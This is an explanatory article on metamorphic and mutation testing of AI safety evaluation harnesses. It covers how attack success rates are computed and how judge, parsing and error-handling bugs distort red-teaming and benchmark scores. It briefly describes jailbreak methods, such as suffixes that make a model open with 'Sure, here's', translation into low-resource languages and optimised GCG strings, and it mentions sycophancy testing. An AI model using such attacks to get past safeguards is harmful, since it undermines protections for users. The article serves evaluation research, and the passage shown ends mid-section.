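# Metamorphic and mutation testing of AI safety evaluation harnesses

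## What a safety evaluation harness does and how its errors stay hidden

A safety evaluation harness is the software that runs a safety test on an AI model. It loads a set of test requests, sends them to the model, grades the replies and reports a score. Much of this testing is red teaming, in which the tester acts as an attacker and tries to get the model to produce something it would normally refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. A prompt that succeeds is called a jailbreak.

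The score is usually an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtained a harmful answer. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found an ASR in 66 of them. A run can produce thousands of replies, so people seldom read them all. Instead, a part of the harness called the judge labels them, so in practice the ASR is the share of requests for which the judge labels the attack a success. Researchers use the ASR to draw conclusions about the target model, the model whose behaviour the harness measures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, list the common conclusions: that one system is more vulnerable than another, that a new safeguard has helped, and that one attack is more effective than others. An error in the harness can distort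 any of these conclusions.

### One request, five stages

Consider an evaluation with 200 harmful requests. An attack rewrites each request, the target model gives up to K replies to the rewritten version, and a judge labels every reply harmful or not. A request counts as a success if the judge labels any of its replies harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write this common form of the ASR as

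$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\,\right]$$

Here n is the number of requests (200), q_i is request number i, y_it is the target model's reply to it on attempt t, and J is the judge, which returns 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. The bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The result is a fraction of requests, not of replies. With K = 10, the target model may give 2,000 replies. Thirty harmful replies give an ASR of 15% if each answers a different request, but only 1.5% if they all answer the same three requests.

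A safety evaluation harness turns a file of requests into a final percentage in five stages: dataset, prompt, inference, extraction and scoring, and aggregation. This division comes from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks by Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026).

At the dataset stage, the harness loads a request. One request in AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful requests, asks for a letter to someone's employer with false accusations that will ruin the person's reputation. At the prompt stage, the attack turns the request into the text the target model will receive. It might add a suffix telling the model to open its answer with "Sure, here's", or encode the words in another set of symbols. One attack in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues translates the request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu or Guarani. The harness must also keep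 the original wording for the judge.

During inference, the harness sends the prompt to the target model, often over the internet through a company's programming interface (API). The call's settings include the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, and a limit on reply length. The harness repeats the call up to K times and may stop once an attempt succeeds.

At the extraction and scoring stage, the harness pulls the text out of the API's response, translates it back into English if the attack requires it, and passes it to the judge with the original request. The simplest judge is a keyword rule that counts any reply without typical refusal phrases as a success. Wan and colleagues found such rules in 18.4% of the papers they reviewed, trained classifiers in 51.3%, and language models with written grading instructions in 46.1%. Many papers combined several kinds. Some judges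 give a grade, for instance from 1 to 5, which the harness turns into a yes or no using a cutoff. The aggregation stage then combines the labels. The letter to the employer adds at most one success to the total, however many of its replies the judge labelled harmful.

Large public evaluations have the same structure. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the industry consortium MLCommons that tests eight models on 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of hazard. The models receive the requests both in plain form and after attacks have rewritten them, and a group of language-model judges grades the replies. Across all models and attacks, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% under attack.

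### Bugs, unreported choices and scores that miss their target

A percentage from such a pipeline can lead to a wrong conclusion because the code has a bug, because its developers made a defensible choice and did not report it, or because the score does not measure the safety property it is cited as evidence for. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

A coding bug makes the harness do something its authors did not intend. Suppose that in the 200-request evaluation the attack stores its rewritten text in one variable and the inference code reads another. The target model then receives 200 plain requests and refuses nearly all of them, and the authors publish a low ASR for an attack that never took place. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), a study of four models with 100 automated runs each, describes a real case.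 An early draft reported a 42% refusal rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The control program had put refusals and failed calls under one label, and when Erdem went back through the full logs, all 91 supposed refusals were error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers.

Competent people can also disagree about choices that are not errors. The clearest example is the number of attempts. If each reply to a request has an independent probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, that chance is 1% with one attempt and about 60% with 90, although the attack is no better. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 published test prompts, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature and got an ASR of 83%. The study that first published the prompts took one reply to each and reported 31%, using a similar but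 not identical judge. Neither number is a mistake, but a reader who sees only "ASR" cannot tell which quantity it is. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the term ambiguously and omit its computation from their released code.

The cutoff on a graded scale can also change the attack success rate (ASR). Wan and colleagues used one judge's grades on a scale of 1 to 5 and counted grades of 3 or higher as successes, which gave an ASR of 4.6%. Counting only grade 5, as some published work does, gave 1.3%.

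The ASR also depends on how the harness counts requests that never get a proper reply. Suppose the company hosting the model blocks 40 of the 200 requests before the model can answer, and the attack succeeds on 16 of the other 160. The ASR is 8% if the blocked requests stay in the total and 10% if they are dropped. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical safety, gives blocked requests the safest label because it treats a block as part of how the deployed system behaves. It also reports how often blocks occurred and repeats the analysis without them, so readers can see how this choice affects the results. Users can configure many such choices in Inspect, a framework for building harnesses developed by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, a run stops at the first error by default, but a user can let it continue until errors pass a threshold,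 or have failed cases scored on whatever state the program had reached. A refusal by a provider's content filter counts as an error only if the user asks for that.

Even with correct code and full reporting, the score may not measure what people think it measures. For example, under the translation attack, the final reply to the request for the letter to the employer was little more than that request translated back into English. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies from one target model, Vicuna, and found that 31 merely translated the request. Such a reply contains no refusal phrase, so a keyword rule counts it as a success, as designed. Over three target models, the translation attack scored 96.0% with the keyword rule and 2.7% with a language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were. The 96.0% is an accurate count of replies without refusal phrases, but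 a poor measure of how often the attack obtains harmful help.

Errors can also come from the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a prompt whose writers had labeled it harmful, although it asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering it raises a model's ASR but is not dangerous.

A judge's errors can distort a comparison even if its overall accuracy is the same for every model. Call the true success rate α, the judge's rate of catching truly harmful replies TPR (true positive rate) and its rate of flagging harmless ones FPR (false positive rate). With one reply per request, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected score is

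$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, half of each system's replies are harmful, and the judge labels about 80% of each system's replies correctly. For the first system, the judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, which gives a score of 60%. For the second, those rates are 76% and 16%, which gives a score of 46%. The judge's errors account for the entire 14-point gap. These figures are hypothetical, but Maple and colleagues found that the language-model judges in the MLCommons benchmark did make errors, tending to label safe replies as unsafe.

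The cases are not always clearly separate. Wan and colleagues traced why judges disagreed over the same replies. Some disagreements reflected different ideas of harm, some came from the cutoff, and some were plain errors, as when OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, a test oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output is correct. An oracle for a program that sorts numbers can check that each number is at least as large as the one before it and that none are missing. Many programs have no such simple oracle. In their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour the test oracle problem. They define the "ground truth" as an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know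 it except in the most trivial cases.

This problem is severe for a red-teaming harness, because people run it to find an ASR they don't already know. If the 200-request evaluation prints 4% when the right figure is 20%, nothing about the 4% looks wrong, so it goes into the paper. Earlier results are little help in spotting the error. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack called GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters to the request, scored from 4% to 90% on the same 50 requests, depending on the target model and the judge, so almost any number would look believable by comparison.

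Reading the replies reveals only some of the errors. In the study by Wan and colleagues, the first author labelled 1,040 replies by hand, following a written guideline. An annotator with programming experience can judge whether a code snippet would work, but may accept a made-up claim about the history or geography of an unfamiliar country as plausible. Wan and colleagues therefore treat the labels as one reference point and not as the truth. Human labels also check only the judge. If the harness in the example had sent the plain requests instead of the rewritten ones, the ASR would still be wrong even with flawless labels on all 2,000 replies.

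### Failures that look like safety

Errors that lower the ASR are especially easy to miss, because the result is "safe" whether the model resisted an attack or the attack never reached it. Empty replies, timed-out calls and judge crashes that the harness records as zeros also count as "safe". Errors that raise the ASR are easier to notice. In the translation experiment, for example, anyone who reads the supposed successes will find requests where there should be answers.

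Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, tested the abilities of the same open models through several API providers and deliberately scored failed calls as wrong answers. Rate limits, empty or cut-off replies and timeouts lowered the scores. A developer whose model does badly for such reasons has a strong motive to complain, and evaluators can often compare their result with a published score. In a safety test, the same failures usually make the model look better, and its developer has less reason to object.

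A harness's scoring can hide the difference between a refusal and an empty reply. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains that Inspect gives detected refusals and empty replies the same label, which means the model produced nothing to grade. The label is worth 0 by default, and the usual averaging step converts it to that number before the program computes the final metrics. In an evaluation that scores 1 for a harmful reply, an empty reply therefore looks the same as resistance. Scorers can record the reason in a separate field, with distinct values for a refusal, an empty reply and a grader failure, so the logs can still preserve the difference.

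Repeated attempts reduce the effect of these failures but don't reveal them. If each reply has a 10% chance of being harmful, ten replies to a request give a 65% chance of at least one harmful reply. If half of the calls fail, the remaining five replies give a 41% chance. The ASR drops by more than a third but still looks ordinary.

A lost reply can raise the score. A keyword rule finds no refusal phrase in an empty reply and counts it as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a classifier that flagged replies consisting only of an end-of-text marker, until its authors filtered them out. Whether the error raises or lowers the score depends on how the judge treats empty replies, which papers seldom report.

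Three of the eight models in the MLCommons benchmark produced fewer unsafe replies under attack than in response to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations: the models may be robust, they may have failed to understand the rewritten prompts, they may have refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks, or the judges and generation settings may have caused the effect. The scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right. Maple and colleagues observe that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". A harness can have the same defect, called a vacuous pass, when a check reports success without having examined what it was meant to examine.

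### Testing the model, the judge or the rest of the harness

Two software engineering methods can expose such errors even when the true ASR is unknown. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes a program's input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks whether the outputs from the original and changed inputs fit the prediction. In mutation testing, the tester makes copies of a program, puts one deliberate fault in each, and counts how many of the faults the existing tests detect.

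Metamorphic tests reveal different faults depending on what they are applied to. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys 93 studies, and those that use metamorphic testing to find faults generally test a language model or a system built around one. If the target model refuses a request and then complies with a paraphrase of it, the tester has learned something about the model, but the harness may have worked perfectly.

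Testing a judge requires keeping the replies fixed. Wan and colleagues gave eight judges the same 1,040 replies to the GCG attack. All eight rejected 918 of the replies and accepted 10, but they split over the other 112. As a result, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge. The choice of judge could also change how models ranked. Llama 2 appeared more vulnerable than Llama 3 under one classifier, though the difference was not statistically significant, and less vulnerable under another. The human labels showed little difference between the two models.

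The rest of the harness is the code that loads requests, applies the attack, makes the calls, extracts the text and adds up the labels. It has to be tested with the model and the judge held fixed. On a complete run, variation in the target model's answers between runs, an inconsistent judge and a batch of dropped prompts can all shift the ASR by the same few points. The tester can remove the first two by replacing the target model with a stub, a simple program with fixed, known replies, and the judge with a fixed table of labels. Any remaining discrepancy then comes from the code.

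## Surveys and audits of published evaluation code

The largest checks of evaluation code come from outside AI safety, where researchers have tested the programs that score machine-written summaries, multiple-choice exams and cybersecurity quizzes. These programs have much the same stages as a red-teaming harness, though they do not compute an attack success rate (ASR). Their faults therefore give some idea of what to expect in a harness.

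### ROUGE and its many implementations

ROUGE is a family of scores for machine-written text, introduced by Chin-Yew Lin in 2004. Each score measures how much a model's summary overlaps with a person's summary of the same article, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. Lin's own program, ROUGE-1.5.5, is the standard. Other programmers have since written packages that should give the same scores. Some of these packages call Lin's program, and others replace it with new code.

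In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) searched the full text of about 100,000 machine learning papers, found 2,834 that computed ROUGE, and examined them with 831 related codebases. Of these papers, 35% named the package they used, 5% listed its settings, and 12% released code that included the ROUGE calculation. By a lenient standard, which a paper could meet just by naming its package and settings, 20% gave enough detail for others to repeat the scoring.

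A missing setting, though not an error, can matter more than the difference between two models. Grusky used ten alternative ROUGE configurations to score a summariser that copies the first three sentences of a news article. Stemming, which reduces words to a common root so that "collapse" matches "collapsed", raised ROUGE-1 by 1.68 points, while the five best models on the same dataset differed by 0.50 points on average. Removing the breaks between sentences lowered ROUGE-L by 11.17 points.

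Grusky then tested all 17 nonstandard packages that had at least two citations in the reviewed papers. He ran each one on the same 13,000 or so summaries and compared every score with the one from ROUGE-1.5.5. This avoids the oracle problem, because nobody has to know how good a summary is. The packages are presented as reproductions of Lin's program, so any difference from it is a defect. The same test would not work for most red-teaming harnesses, because the ASR has no agreed definition, let alone a reference program.

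Sixteen of the 17 packages had scoring errors. One package split the text into single characters instead of words and got every score wrong. Google's package gave the right ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores when stemming was off, but its default version of ROUGE-L was wrong for 97% of summaries. Another scored each summary correctly and then added random noise when it combined the scores. The one package that passed came bundled with a faulty one of the same name. According to Grusky, nobody had previously validated any of the packages against the original.

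### How 755 papers became 2,000

Of the 2,834 papers, 755 cited a package with errors, 244 cited a correct one and 1,835 cited none. Faulty packages therefore made up 76% of the citations. Grusky assumed that they were equally common among the papers that cited nothing, and scaled up the 755 accordingly:

$$\frac{755}{0.35} \approx 2{,}157$$

Grusky reports the result as "2,000+" papers. The 755 is a count, but the larger figure assumes that faulty packages are as common among papers that don't name their package as among those that do, which cannot be confirmed from the papers. If they were only half as common, the total would be about 1,450.

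A paper that cites a faulty package may also still report correct scores. For example, 125 papers cited a package that always applies stemming. The package made no errors when stemming was wanted, but up to 56% of its scores were wrong when stemming was not wanted. A paper that used Google's package only for ROUGE-1 without stemming would also have correct scores. On the other hand, Grusky counted a paper as correct whenever it cited Lin's program directly, although some of these papers may have used faulty code of their own to run it.

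The clearest damage to published results comes from a Microsoft package that 221 papers cited, many of them on image captioning. ROUGE normally combines two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference text, and recall, R, is the share of the reference's words that the model reproduced. The combined score is

$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

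With β = 1, precision and recall count equally. The Microsoft package used β = 1.2, which favours recall. Its version history indicates that the developers had confused two settings of the original program. A caption with a precision of 30% and a recall of 50% should score 37.5, but the package gives it 39.3. A shorter caption with a precision of 50% and a recall of 30% should also score 37.5, but gets 35.9. The error can therefore put a wordy system ahead of an equally good concise one, even when the same package scores both.

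In a second case, the language models BART and PEGASUS have published ROUGE-1 scores of 44.16 and 44.17 on the same news dataset. Grusky found signs that the BART team had scored without stemming and the PEGASUS team with it. If stemming raised BART's score as much as it raised the three-sentence summariser's, BART would lead by more than a point. This is a guess because Grusky copied both scores from the papers and did not rescore the summaries. BART's result is also harder to reproduce now, because the package its developers seem to have used later turned stemming on by default.

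Grusky also showed how much a defect could inflate a score. The three-sentence summariser got a ROUGE-1 of 73.89 under the package that splits text into characters, against 40.34 under the original program. The best published model in the comparison scored 47.78. No one had published such a result for the summariser, so the example shows only the bug's potential effect.

The tests used the package versions available on 1 January 2023, and later versions may behave differently. But fixing a package does not correct the papers that relied on the old version. None of the five major conferences outside computational linguistics that Grusky covered had a formal policy on corrections or retractions at the time of the review. Grusky found nine recorded retractions among 110,689 papers in the citation database.

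### Three programs for one exam

In 2023, users of a public ranking of language models noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower there on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences between programs that were all supposed to run the same exam.

The original program, from the exam's creators at Berkeley, takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as the model's answer. Stanford's program, HELM, requires the correct letter to be the model's most likely next word out of its whole vocabulary. The ranking used a harness from the research lab EleutherAI, which at that time compared the probabilities of the full answers, letter and text together. The programs also worded the prompts slightly differently.

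The largest LLaMA model scored 63.6% with the original program, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with EleutherAI's harness. Other models scored higher with EleutherAI's harness, such as GPT-NeoX-20B, which rose from 26.2% with the original program to 33.3%. The ranking therefore changed too. Falcon-40B beat the largest LLaMA with EleutherAI's harness (52.7% to 48.8%) but lost to it with the original program (55.8% to 63.6%).

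Each of the three methods is a reasonable way to get an answer from a model, not a coding bug. The mistake was to treat their results as the same quantity. This case did lead to a correction. While Hugging Face was preparing its analysis, volunteers changed EleutherAI's harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models.

### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

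Berriche and colleagues applied their five pipeline stages, described in the previous section, to eight cybersecurity benchmarks. The benchmarks contain 23 tasks and 48,662 questions in total, and the team ran ten models on them. They found 15 failure modes, which they define as recurring features of an evaluation that can change a model's score without any change in its ability. Each benchmark had at least two.

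The largest loss at the inference stage occurred in RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions. Its released code makes the server end a reply at the first newline. This is harmless for a model that answers in a single line, and it removes any chatter after the answer. But Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first and starts a new line right after opening it, so the server ends the reply before the model gives an answer. The extraction code then receives an empty text, and the harness marks the question wrong. Qwen3.6 scored 0.0% on all five tasks.

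Berriche and colleagues removed the newline rule, raised the reply limit from 100 to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), and deleted the reasoning before looking for the answer. Qwen3.6 then averaged 85.9%, with individual tasks ranging from 81.4% to 90.1%. This average reflects all three changes together, since the old length limit could also have cut the reasoning short. The newline rule did not affect the other nine models in this way, so a developer who had tested the code on any of them would have had no reason to suspect the rule.

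A score of 0.0% on a four-option exam suggests a fault, because guessing gives about 25%. In a red-teaming harness whose judge labels empty replies harmless, the same fault would give an attack success rate of 0%, which would be mistaken for safety.

Other settings changed scores by similar amounts:

| Benchmark and model | Cause | The two scores | Replies compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEval, GPT-5.4 | The benchmark allowed 5 tokens per reply, but the provider required a limit of at least 16 | 0.3% and 81.4% | New |
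| CyberMetric, Primus-Merged | The paper specified random sampling, but the code in effect always took the likeliest word | 57.2% and 17.2% | New |
| RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged | One rule compared the whole reply with the correct answer, the other only its beginning | 0.3% and 80.0% | Stored |
| CTI-Bench, Gemma-4 | One rule left unreadable answers out of the total, the other counted them as wrong | 100.0% and 0.2% | Stored |

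In the SecEval case, the provider rejected all 2,189 requests. The harness saved the error messages as replies and searched them for the letters A to D, so the 0.3% comes from accidental matches. Erdem found a similar fault in a red-teaming draft, where messages from overloaded servers were mistaken for refusals. In the CTI-Bench case, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both happened to be right.

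These cases differ in how firmly they establish a defect. Grading an error message as an answer is clearly a defect. CyberMetric's code contradicts its paper, so at least one of them is wrong. RedSage-Bench computes scores under both matching rules and does not specify which one counts, which is a gap in its specification rather than a wrong result. Some researchers accept leaving unreadable answers out of a total, but this becomes badly misleading when it discards 998 answers out of 1,000.

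To see how common such gaps are, Berriche and colleagues compared each benchmark's documentation with its code on nine settings, making 72 comparisons in all. The two agreed in 28 cases and contradicted each other in 8. In the remaining 36, the documentation did not specify the setting. Only the 8 contradictions are evidence of a mistake. Where the documentation omits a setting, two careful teams could run the same benchmark and get different scores without either making an error.

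### Stored replies and new replies

The last column of the table marks a difference in what the comparisons can prove. In the first method, which Berriche and colleagues call re-scoring, they take the replies a model has already given and change only a later step, such as the extraction rule or the way the harness computes the total. Both calculations use the same replies, so the changed step accounts for the entire difference between the results. Anyone with the stored replies can repeat the calculation and get the same result.

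That does not work for a fault in the prompt, the length limit or the stop rule, because these affect what the model writes. The team then has to ask the model the questions again, which they call re-generation. The new score reflects the corrected setting, but it can also reflect random variation between runs or an unannounced update by the company hosting the model. These other causes hardly matter when the gap is 80 points, but they could account for all of a two-point gap.

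Sometimes neither method isolated the effect. CyberMetric's prompt required answers in the form "ANSWER: X", where X is a letter. The model Foundation-Sec returned nothing for 490 of the 500 questions. Berriche and colleagues compared its score of 1.0% with the median of 91.9% for unaffected models and labelled the gap an estimate, since Foundation-Sec might have scored below those models anyway.

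If the developers of a red-teaming harness keep the raw replies, they only have to re-score them after changing the judge, the cutoff or the treatment of blocked requests. Berriche and colleagues re-scored their stored replies to check their judge. GPT-5.4 had graded all ten models, including itself, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the replies of the nine models other than Sonnet on 22 of the 23 tasks. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of more than 437,000 verdicts. A fault in the code that applies the attack takes more work to correct, because the target model has to answer every prompt again.

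### Changes in rank

Large errors in single scores do not necessarily change how models rank, so Berriche and colleagues ran all ten models through a new harness that applies the same rules to every benchmark wherever the tasks allow it. Every model except GPT-5.4 moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on all eight benchmarks. On a set of 100 questions from the security part of MMLU, the new ranking partly reversed the old one, with a rank correlation of −0.47 (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the exact reverse). All four models that their developers had specialised for cybersecurity fell on that set.

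The choice of questions does not explain these shifts in rank. The team drew 5,000 random samples of the questions, and every shift of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. They did not measure how much the rankings would vary if the models answered the same questions again.

The new ranking is not necessarily the right one, because the common harness also rests on debatable choices, such as whether to give partial credit and whether to grade a written answer or the probabilities of the answer letters. Berriche and colleagues acknowledge that other choices would be defensible. Their experiment is good evidence that the published order depends on the harness, but weaker evidence that any particular claim about two models was false, because several settings changed at once and some of the original ones were legitimate.

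### Pitfalls that are not bugs

Other surveys cover more papers but count a much wider range of problems. *Chasing Shadows*, by Evertz, Risse and colleagues, reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls, such as test questions that also occur in the training data, or inputs too long for the model to read in full. Every paper had at least one full or partial pitfall, and the papers' authors discussed only 15.7% of the cases.

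A paper can have a pitfall without having faulty code. The most common pitfall, fully present in 53 of the 72 papers, was failing to identify the exact version of the model. This is an omission in the report, and the results may still be accurate for the version the researchers used. A pitfall closer to the concerns of red teaming is using a language model to label data without checking its labels. The reviewers found it fully present in eight papers, partly present in six and likely present in one.

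A result can be impossible to interpret if the paper doesn't name the model version. Evertz and colleagues repeated a published experiment on detecting hateful posts. The original paper had identified its model only as GPT-4. One version of GPT-4 caught 82% of the hateful posts and another caught 41%. If a red-teaming harness used the model as its judge, a change of that size could cut the measured attack success rate by about half even though the target model hadn't changed.

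Samsonau (2026) used *scicode-lint* to search for mistakes in the code of published papers that apply AI to the natural and social sciences. The tool uses a small language model to look for 66 kinds of methodological mistake. In 24 of 32 papers (75%), a larger language model confirmed at least one finding. This percentage is weak evidence of how many results are wrong, because some of the 66 kinds, such as slow loops, affect only speed, and Samsonau did not measure whether fixing the mistakes would change any published result.

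### Issues that users report, and faulty questions

Problem reports from people who tried to use published code are another source of evidence. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,553 such reports from GitHub issues, covering 1,149 papers from major machine learning conferences. Depending on the conference, between 52% and 59% of the reports were classed as "silent wrong setup", meaning that the released code, data or settings do not match what the paper describes, even if each script runs without an error message. Crashes, which are easier to notice, made up a smaller share.

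These numbers don't measure how common such problems are, because Li and colleagues started from 12,686 accepted papers and kept only those with public code and at least one relevant issue. A paper can drop out because its code is sound, nobody tried to run it, or it released no code. The records also contain little information about repairs. Maintainers had closed 4,286 of the issues, but only 150 had a clear code change that fixed the problem. The others may have ended with an explanation, a missing file or no solution.

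The questions and answer keys can be faulty too. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Sanmi Koyejo, Sang Truong and colleagues at Stanford, presents a way to find such faults without reading every question. According to Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), the researchers use statistics to flag questions that an unusual number of models get wrong. A language model then explains what may be wrong with each flagged question, and people review the result. In one benchmark the correct answer was "$5" and the grader rejected "5 dollars", an error in the scoring code that first shows up as a suspiciously hard question.

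Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the questions that the method flagged had real flaws. Berriche and colleagues tried a simpler filter, which flagged a question when at least half of the models with readable answers gave the same answer and the answer key marked it wrong. An automated check against official security sources confirmed an incorrect answer key in 238 of 998 flagged questions (23.8%). Both percentages cover only questions that the filters picked out as suspicious, so neither estimates the share of faulty questions in a whole benchmark.

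Stanford HAI reports that correcting the questions moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place in one comparison. The researchers have offered to help developers repair their benchmarks, but Koyejo called the response "mixed": most developers agree that measurements should be more reliable, though many are reluctant to commit to continuous maintenance.

### From defects to conclusions

None of these surveys counted how many published conclusions would reverse if the code were correct. Counting them would require the original model outputs, the exact settings and a corrected program, and most papers do not supply all three. Of the papers that Grusky reviewed, 88% had not released their scoring code. If the outputs are gone, researchers have to run the model again, and the old version may no longer be available.

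Even a proven defect in a scoring program may not change how systems rank. An error that adds two points to every system's score preserves their order, but a half-point error that affects only one system can reverse a lead of 0.3. The prevalence of faulty packages is therefore a poor guide to the number of false findings. It is better evidence that researchers cannot assume a scoring program is correct because hundreds of published papers have used it.

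Inspecting the code can reveal some of these faults in advance. Li and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and the code, hid the users' reports, and asked them to list likely problems without running anything. For about 90% of the papers from one 2026 conference, the best agent named at least one problem related to a real report, but it pinpointed only 25.4% of the individual problems. Missing files and mismatched settings were the easiest to spot. The agent did worse on programs that ran to the end but produced the wrong numbers, because finding those often requires running the code and checking its output.

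## Errors reported in red-teaming and safety evaluations

In late 2024, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same test on the same AI model and got three different scores. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes the exercise, which was a trial run for joint safety testing. The test covered school mathematics, but the faults that caused the different scores can occur in any harness that has to find an answer in free text. Researchers have since reported similar faults in tests of bias, refusal and jailbreaks.

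### Three institutes and one model

American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren. Each team showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American team measured a score of 96.4%, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%, even though the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples.

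The teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how each harness found the final answer in a reply, and to the token limit, which can cut off the model's reasoning before it reaches an answer. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2% and its error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of the errors in the first result came from the harness.

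The case is hard to classify because the parsing fault is a bug, the token limit is a legitimate choice, and the institutes did not report how much each contributed.

The teams also ran SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, and this time they deliberately varied the prompts. The American team scored 82.7 with detailed instructions and a request for step-by-step reasoning. With basic instructions, Singapore scored 77.5 and the United Kingdom 73.3. This gap is wider than the one on GSM8K, but it involves no error, and readers can trace it to the prompts because the teams documented them.

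The institutes used old benchmarks because they wanted to study the process of joint testing, not the safety of the model. Errors were unusually easy to find because GSM8K has an answer key and each team could compare its result with two others. A team working alone would have had little reason to doubt a score of 89.9%. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the network held a second exercise in February 2025 and a third on AI agents, which covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity.

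### Bugs in a study of four safety benchmarks

The joint exercise prompted David Gringras, a physician at Harvard, to measure how much safety scores depend on test conditions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on 2,617 test items from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The third benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench to test whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The fourth tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses.

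Each model answered every item in four ways: directly, and through three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times and combine the results. This produced 62,808 records. Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data, and later excluded 2,696 records, leaving 60,112. The scores are shares of safe answers.

The clearest bug appeared in a side experiment with commercial software for building AI agents. The test, a control that did not measure safety, used two-option questions about AI. If the scoring code could not find a clearly marked answer, it took any standalone capital letter, so it recorded a reply beginning "I can determine that..." as "I", which was not one of the options. One product, CrewAI, tended to give single-letter replies, which the code read correctly. It appeared to be 48 points better than another, the OpenAI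 Agents SDK, whose replies averaged 765 characters.

When Gringras restricted the rule to the letters A to E, the gap shrank from 48 points to 15. The bug therefore accounted for about 33 points, and Gringras attributes the rest to the formatting of the replies. A rule that accepts any standalone letter from A to E can still score replies incorrectly, for instance when a sentence opens with the article "A". The main study did not have this bug because its code accepted only letters that were valid options for the question. Gringras wrote the second scorer later, under more time pressure, and left that check out.

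The same side experiment contained a second bug. For some BBQ questions, the correct answer is "unknown" because the passage does not give enough information. BBQ stores the answer options in a separate field from the question, and the new code loaded only the question. The models never saw the "unknown" option and could not choose it, so its rate was 0% for all four models and all three products. This looked like strong evidence that agent software makes models more biased.

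Gringras found both bugs by reading the prompts and replies next to the scores. The study also included a specification curve, which repeats an analysis under many combinations of reasonable choices to test whether the conclusion depends on them. The curve did not reveal the letter bug. If every version of the analysis uses the same wrong labels, they can all agree on a wrong result.

A third error affected a published claim. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an informal early account of the study, ranked Gemini 3 Pro last on the sycophancy test, with only 6.0% of its answers resisting the user's opinion. It also reported that all three scaffolds improved the average across models, by 2.1 to 2.5 points. The revised paper excludes all 2,000 Gemini records on this test because a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them. It also drops 66 GPT-5.2 records that were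 stored with the wrong prompt. In the remaining data, the scaffolds improved the average by 0.3, 2.1 and 0.4 points, and only the 2.1-point improvement was statistically significant. No score had looked impossible, and checking the scoring code alone would not have revealed that the wrong model had answered.

### A keyword judge and four findings

Gringras first scored the refusal benchmark with keyword rules, a departure from the registered plan, and then rescored it with a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. The two methods agreed poorly across 11,622 replies, with a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

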